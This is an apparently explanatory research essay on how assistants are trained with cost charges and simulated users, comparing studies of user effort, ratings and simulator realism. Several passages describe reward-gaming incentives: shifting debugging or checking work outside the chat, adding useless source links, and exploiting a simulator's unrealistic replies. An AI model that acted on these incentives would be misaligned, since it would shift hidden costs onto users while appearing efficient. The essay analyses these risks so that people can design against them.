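The first dataset contains 228 sessions in which a person worked with an agent based on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two shared a workspace with an editor and tools such as travel search or a notebook for running code. The tasks were planning a trip, analyzing a table and summarizing related research. In the second dataset, 42 university students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large collection of chatbot conversations and present the result as a chart.

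A language model scored each finished product from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed fairly well with the researchers' own (rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.74). Their cost measure gives the agent's tokens half weight because people usually read faster than they write, though the speeds used earlier would give a weight of about one sixth. They also tried other weights, a count of user tokens alone and a count of turns, and these ranked the sessions similarly. But all these measures come from the transcript, so their agreement doesn't show whether any of them reflects work done outside it.

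A token count can also overstate the user's work. Among sessions that produced top-quality trip plans, token counts varied 70-fold, and the highest was 60,324. Even if the agent wrote all of that text, reading it would take more than six hours, so much of it probably went unread.

The relationship between quality and cost depended on the task. The last column shows whether sessions were more productive when a larger share of the agent's turns were probing questions, which clarify or redirect the task.

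| Task | Correlation of quality with cost | Correlation of probing with productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Related research | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Trip planning | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Table analysis | −0.13 | +0.03 |
| Charts | −0.48 | −0.05 |

When students are making charts, a per-token penalty is less likely to cut useful conversation, but it may not improve the charts either. A student who is stuck will probably talk to the assistant for longer and submit a worse chart, and shortening the conversation wouldn't help them get unstuck.

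Productivity here is quality minus cost, with both put on a common scale within each task. In the most productive quarter of sessions, agents used 44 percent of their turns to probe, compared with 27 percent in the least productive quarter. Users also repaired misunderstandings less often, 0.22 times per session compared with 0.83.

These figures are only correlations, though they seem to favor agents that ask early. Both groups averaged 1.81 probing questions per session. Probing took up a larger share of the productive sessions because those sessions were shorter, which is partly true by definition, since the index counts tokens against a session. Repairs add tokens, so they also lower a session's place in the index. Per turn, repairs were still about half as common in the productive group, which session length alone doesn't explain. Finding out whether early questions prevent repairs would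 take an experiment that made some agents ask early.

### Asking users how it went

Users' ratings would be a weak substitute for counting costs in training. Of the six ratings described earlier, only satisfaction fell reliably with cost at equal quality, and confidence rose with cost in the chart task. Even for satisfaction, cost accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in rank. The ratings also measured quality poorly, since none of the six had a correlation above 0.14 with the scores for the finished product.

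Some of the confidence may have been justified, since a student who spends longer on a chart may also have checked it more carefully. But people can misjudge even how long a task took them. Imai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced developers were 19 percent slower with AI but believed they were 20 percent faster. An assistant trained on such judgments could waste users' time without losing any reward.

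Ratings from simulated users can be too high. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people played customers in 165 customer-service tasks and then rated the agent. Simulated ratings from GPT-5.1 were higher than the people's ratings, and the gap in the overall score was 18 percent of the scale.

### Work outside the chat

Suppose an assistant writes a script with a bug. The user can paste the error message into the chat, about 150 tokens, and get a 100-token correction, or spend twenty minutes finding the bug alone. CToM's coding rates charge the first option the same as 236 assistant tokens and the second nothing. If the success term depends only on whether the script ends up working, the assistant gets a higher reward when the user fixes the bug alone.

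A joint charge strengthens this incentive. A charge on assistant tokens alone would cover only the 100-token correction, but a joint charge also covers the user's turn and the pasted message. An assistant could therefore learn to end its replies with "see the library's documentation if you get an error", so that the user fixes the error outside the chat, where the charge does not apply.

Grading the script as delivered would remove most of this gain, but it wouldn't help with checking, since people also have to check answers that turn out to be right. Suppose the assistant supplies twenty population figures for a report, all correct. Without sources, the user needs two minutes to look up each one, or forty in total. Adding a link beside each figure takes 400 tokens in total and cuts the checking to about seven minutes. At 0.02 per minute, the links save the user time worth 0.67. But at 0.5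 per 1,000 tokens, they reduce the reward by 0.20, and the success term doesn't rise to offset this because the figures are graded as correct with or without links.

A shared workspace like the one in the first dataset could record some of this labor. A developer could count the edits a user makes after the agent's last reply, or the number of times the user has to run the code. The workspace would not record a user looking something up on a phone. The time between messages would include that work, but it would also include any breaks the user took.

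The most reliable approach is again to time people, including their work in other programs, and to use the averages in training. If people took two minutes on average to check a figure without a source, a grader could charge two minutes for each such figure. The grader would have to open the links given as sources, or the assistant could learn to add useless ones.

### Drafts and reviews the user never sees

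CToM doesn't charge for private drafts and predictions "because the user never reads them", as Zeng and colleagues put it. In math, the assistant can generate up to 9,728 tokens in one round, counting a draft and three revisions of up to 2,048 tokens each and four predicted replies of up to 384 tokens each. The budget for visible text is 1,024 tokens.

At the list price used earlier, 9,728 tokens would cost 39 cents, as much as 47 seconds of the user's time at $30 an hour, though CToM's own model is small and much cheaper to run. The wait could cost more than the computing. At 100 tokens a second, a speed chosen only for illustration, the user would wait 97 seconds, worth 81 cents. A typical user reply in math takes about 45 seconds to type, so a round that used all 9,728 tokens to save one reply would not be worth its cost. Most rounds are probably far shorter, since the messages users saw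 averaged about 300 tokens.

If training doesn't charge for hidden work, however, an assistant has a reason to keep revising for even a small chance of avoiding a user turn. The provider then pays for the extra tokens, and the user waits longer. This is cost shifting if the combined burden on the provider and user is greater than that of the avoided turn.

The memory-guided review for customer-service agents adds about eight seconds of model calls per session, which can be close to the time it saves the user. Zhang and colleagues found that it cut the number of questions by 10.9 percent across caps of one, two and three questions. Agents under those caps can ask at most two questions on average, so the review spares the user no more than about 0.22 questions per session. At half a minute per question, that saves less than seven seconds. The review saves time overall only if an avoided question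 would have taken at least 37 seconds. That is likely for someone who has moved on to other work, but that person wouldn't be waiting through the review's eight seconds either.

Hidden tokens and waiting time are easy to measure, because providers already meter tokens for billing and servers record when each reply goes out. Deciding how much to charge for them is harder. If the charge for each hidden token is as high as the charge for a visible one in the script example, the assistant again has a reason to make the user open the spreadsheets. If hidden tokens are charged at their real cost, spending 3,000 of them on reading column names would lower the reward by about 0.005, whereas asking the user question by question would add eight minutes of labor and lower it by 0.16. The developer could charge separately for waiting, but only while the user is waiting, since a job that runs overnight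 takes none of the user's time.

### Costs that come later

None of the studies of trained assistants described so far tested users after the session, so their results don't measure any effect on what people learn. A joint charge could make such an effect worse, because it penalizes user labor, which includes practice.

An assistant can give a student the answer to a statistics problem in 200 tokens and one minute of the student's time, or guide the student through it in 500 tokens and twelve minutes. Both end with a correct answer, worth 1. A charge of 0.5 per 1,000 tokens favors giving the answer by 0.15, and adding 0.02 per minute for the student's time widens the gap to 0.37. Neither charge counts what the student learns. Suppose that a week later, 30 percent of the students who were given the answer can solve a similar problem alone, against 80 percent of those who were guided. If solving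 that second problem is worth 1 as well, guiding the student is better by 0.13.

As with the homework script earlier, the success term has to measure what the student learned. Imai and colleagues suggest measuring retention, transfer to new problems or independent problem solving. A developer could test for these by giving people a related task later without the assistant. Outside education, the goal is less clear. Someone who merges spreadsheets once a year may be happy never to learn how, while an analyst who does it every month may want to understand the method well enough to notice a wrong total.

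Other delayed costs fall on people who were never in the conversation. A script without comments is quicker to write and read today, but a colleague may need an hour to understand it next year. A developer could estimate this cost by timing a second person as they modify the script.

### Users who never leave

All of these costs are harder to notice in training with a simulated user, because a simulator may be no more likely to quit after the tenth question than after the first, while some real people would leave. If 5 percent of users gave up each time the assistant asked something, asking once in the script example would succeed 90 percent of the time, down from 95, and asking question by question would succeed only 77 percent of the time. The two policies tied under a reward for success alone, but with these users the same reward would teach the assistant to ask fewer questions, even without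 an explicit charge for them. With a simulator that never quits, only the explicit charge would discourage the extra questions.

There is good evidence that simulated users stay in conversations too long. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom later paid. A simulator read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages in the same way. Among people who never bought, 25.1 percent of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. The simulated customers were nearly twice as likely as the real ones to be weighing the purchase.

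Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested reduced its average error to about a fifth. But the gap between its errors on buyers and on non-buyers hardly changed, because it also became less interested when playing people who did buy. Making simulated users quit at random would cause the same problem. To put pressure on the assistant at the right moments, they have to quit when the conversation is wasting their time.

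Simulated users also make too few mistakes. *TRACER* (2026) reports that people in real customer-service conversations reveal information bit by bit and often send typos or unfinished messages. Simulated users tend to write clean sentences, so an assistant trained with them gets little practice at preventing misreadings.

Simulated users can also inflate success rates. In the customer-service study, the same agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with a simulator. A joint charge may not capture the difference between simulated and human users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that both took a similar number of turns and used a similar number of words per turn, even though the simulated users were polite about twice as often and asked roughly twice as many questions.

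Simulators can also object too often. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies to assistants that had just agreed or disagreed with something the user said. When the assistant endorsed a user's claim that a judge model rated as wrong, a simulator based on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, objected 58 percent of the time, in effect correcting the person it was supposed to be playing. Real users who replied objected 12 percent of the time.

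A simulated user that reliably catches mistakes and reports them in one message makes guessing look safer than it is. A real user may accept the wrong answer and discover the problem after the chat, when no charge applies. The comparison covers claims that users made, not finished work, so the gap may be different for a broken script. In the customer-service study, by contrast, simulators were less likely than people to push back when an interaction went wrong. A developer would have to test each simulator on the intended task.

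### Building in impatience

Some researchers try to make simulated users less accommodating. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes users who send incomplete messages and become more likely to express anger with each failure or delay. The assistant can react to this anger, but the anger affects training only if it changes the score, for example because the user leaves or a judge takes it into account.

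*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* makes the score depend directly on the simulated user's patience. Its assistant must recover details missing from an image request, and the user may stop answering at a point the assistant can't foresee. The reward is the share of missing details recovered, with no deduction for questions. Because the user might leave after any answer, the assistant does better by asking about the most important detail first. As described earlier, this assistant needed fewer questions and less time with real people, but the limited patience may not be the reason, since its training also rewarded informative questions.

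The amount of information a simulated user volunteers can reverse a result. With GPT-6 Astra and a cap of one question, Zhang and colleagues found that memory-guided review raised the reward by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when users followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody knows which kind of user is more realistic.

### Judging simulators by the assistants they train

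A simulator can differ from a person in many ways without harming training much. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the choice of simulator affects training. They trained copies of the same small assistant with the same method and judge models, and changed only the simulated user.

One simulator was an ordinary model instructed to play a user, which is the usual approach. Another was the same model trained further on the users' side of nearly 270,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. The judges scored whole conversations for quality, and the reward included no charge for effort.

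The researchers then recruited 283 people to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each person saw two assistants' replies side by side and chose the better reply. The table compares their choices with the judges' scores in simulation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages | Wins against the untrained assistant, chosen by people |
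|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training an assistant with the role-playing user raised its score in that simulation by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have seen no meaningful difference between this assistant and the one trained on realistic users. When people compared the two directly, they chose the latter 57.3 percent of the time.

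Better role-playing helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real conversations, the assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one 55.4 percent of the time. The figure rose to 59.9 percent when simulated conversations began with a real user's message, and to 61.3 percent when the simulator also received a personality, such as impatience. Training the simulator on real messages gave 68.4 percent. A larger role-playing model brought no significant further gain, but the simulator trained on real messages did improve with size.

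Training with a role-playing user can still produce an assistant that helps real people. CollabLLM's simulator was a role-player too, and its assistant saved real people time. Suh and colleagues modeled their user study on CollabLLM's but used a different assistant and a different reward, so the two results don't contradict each other. In their study, training with realistic users also helped most in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. In math and coding, the difference between the two trained assistants was not statistically significant.

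The main risk with a joint charge is setting the wrong prices. A developer might raise the price of a user turn until success in simulation starts to fall. If the simulated user volunteers everything in one reply, success will hold up even at a price that almost stops the assistant from asking questions. The assistant would then guess what real users need when they reveal it gradually. But if the simulated user patiently answers whatever the assistant asks, success in simulation can stay high even when the price is too low. The developer can't tell from the simulation alone which error it is making.

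Simulators trained on real messages also have limits. As the assistant changes during training, it leads conversations into situations that the real data didn't cover, and it may learn to exploit the simulator's unrealistic replies. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns at a time. This keeps the simulator closer to its training data, but the assistant may not learn to ask questions whose benefits appear only after those few turns. Even realistic messages don't record the work a user does outside the conversation, such as spending twenty minutes repairing a spreadsheet.

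Testing with a simulator not used in training is an inexpensive first check, and in this study it exposed the same weakness that people noticed. A smaller test with real people should follow. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using both easy and hard tasks to see whether people and simulators rank the agents in the same order. The developer could train versions of the assistant with several settings of the joint charge, then record people's total working time and success with each version. If the version that did best in simulation takes people longer without giving them better results, the setting needs to change.
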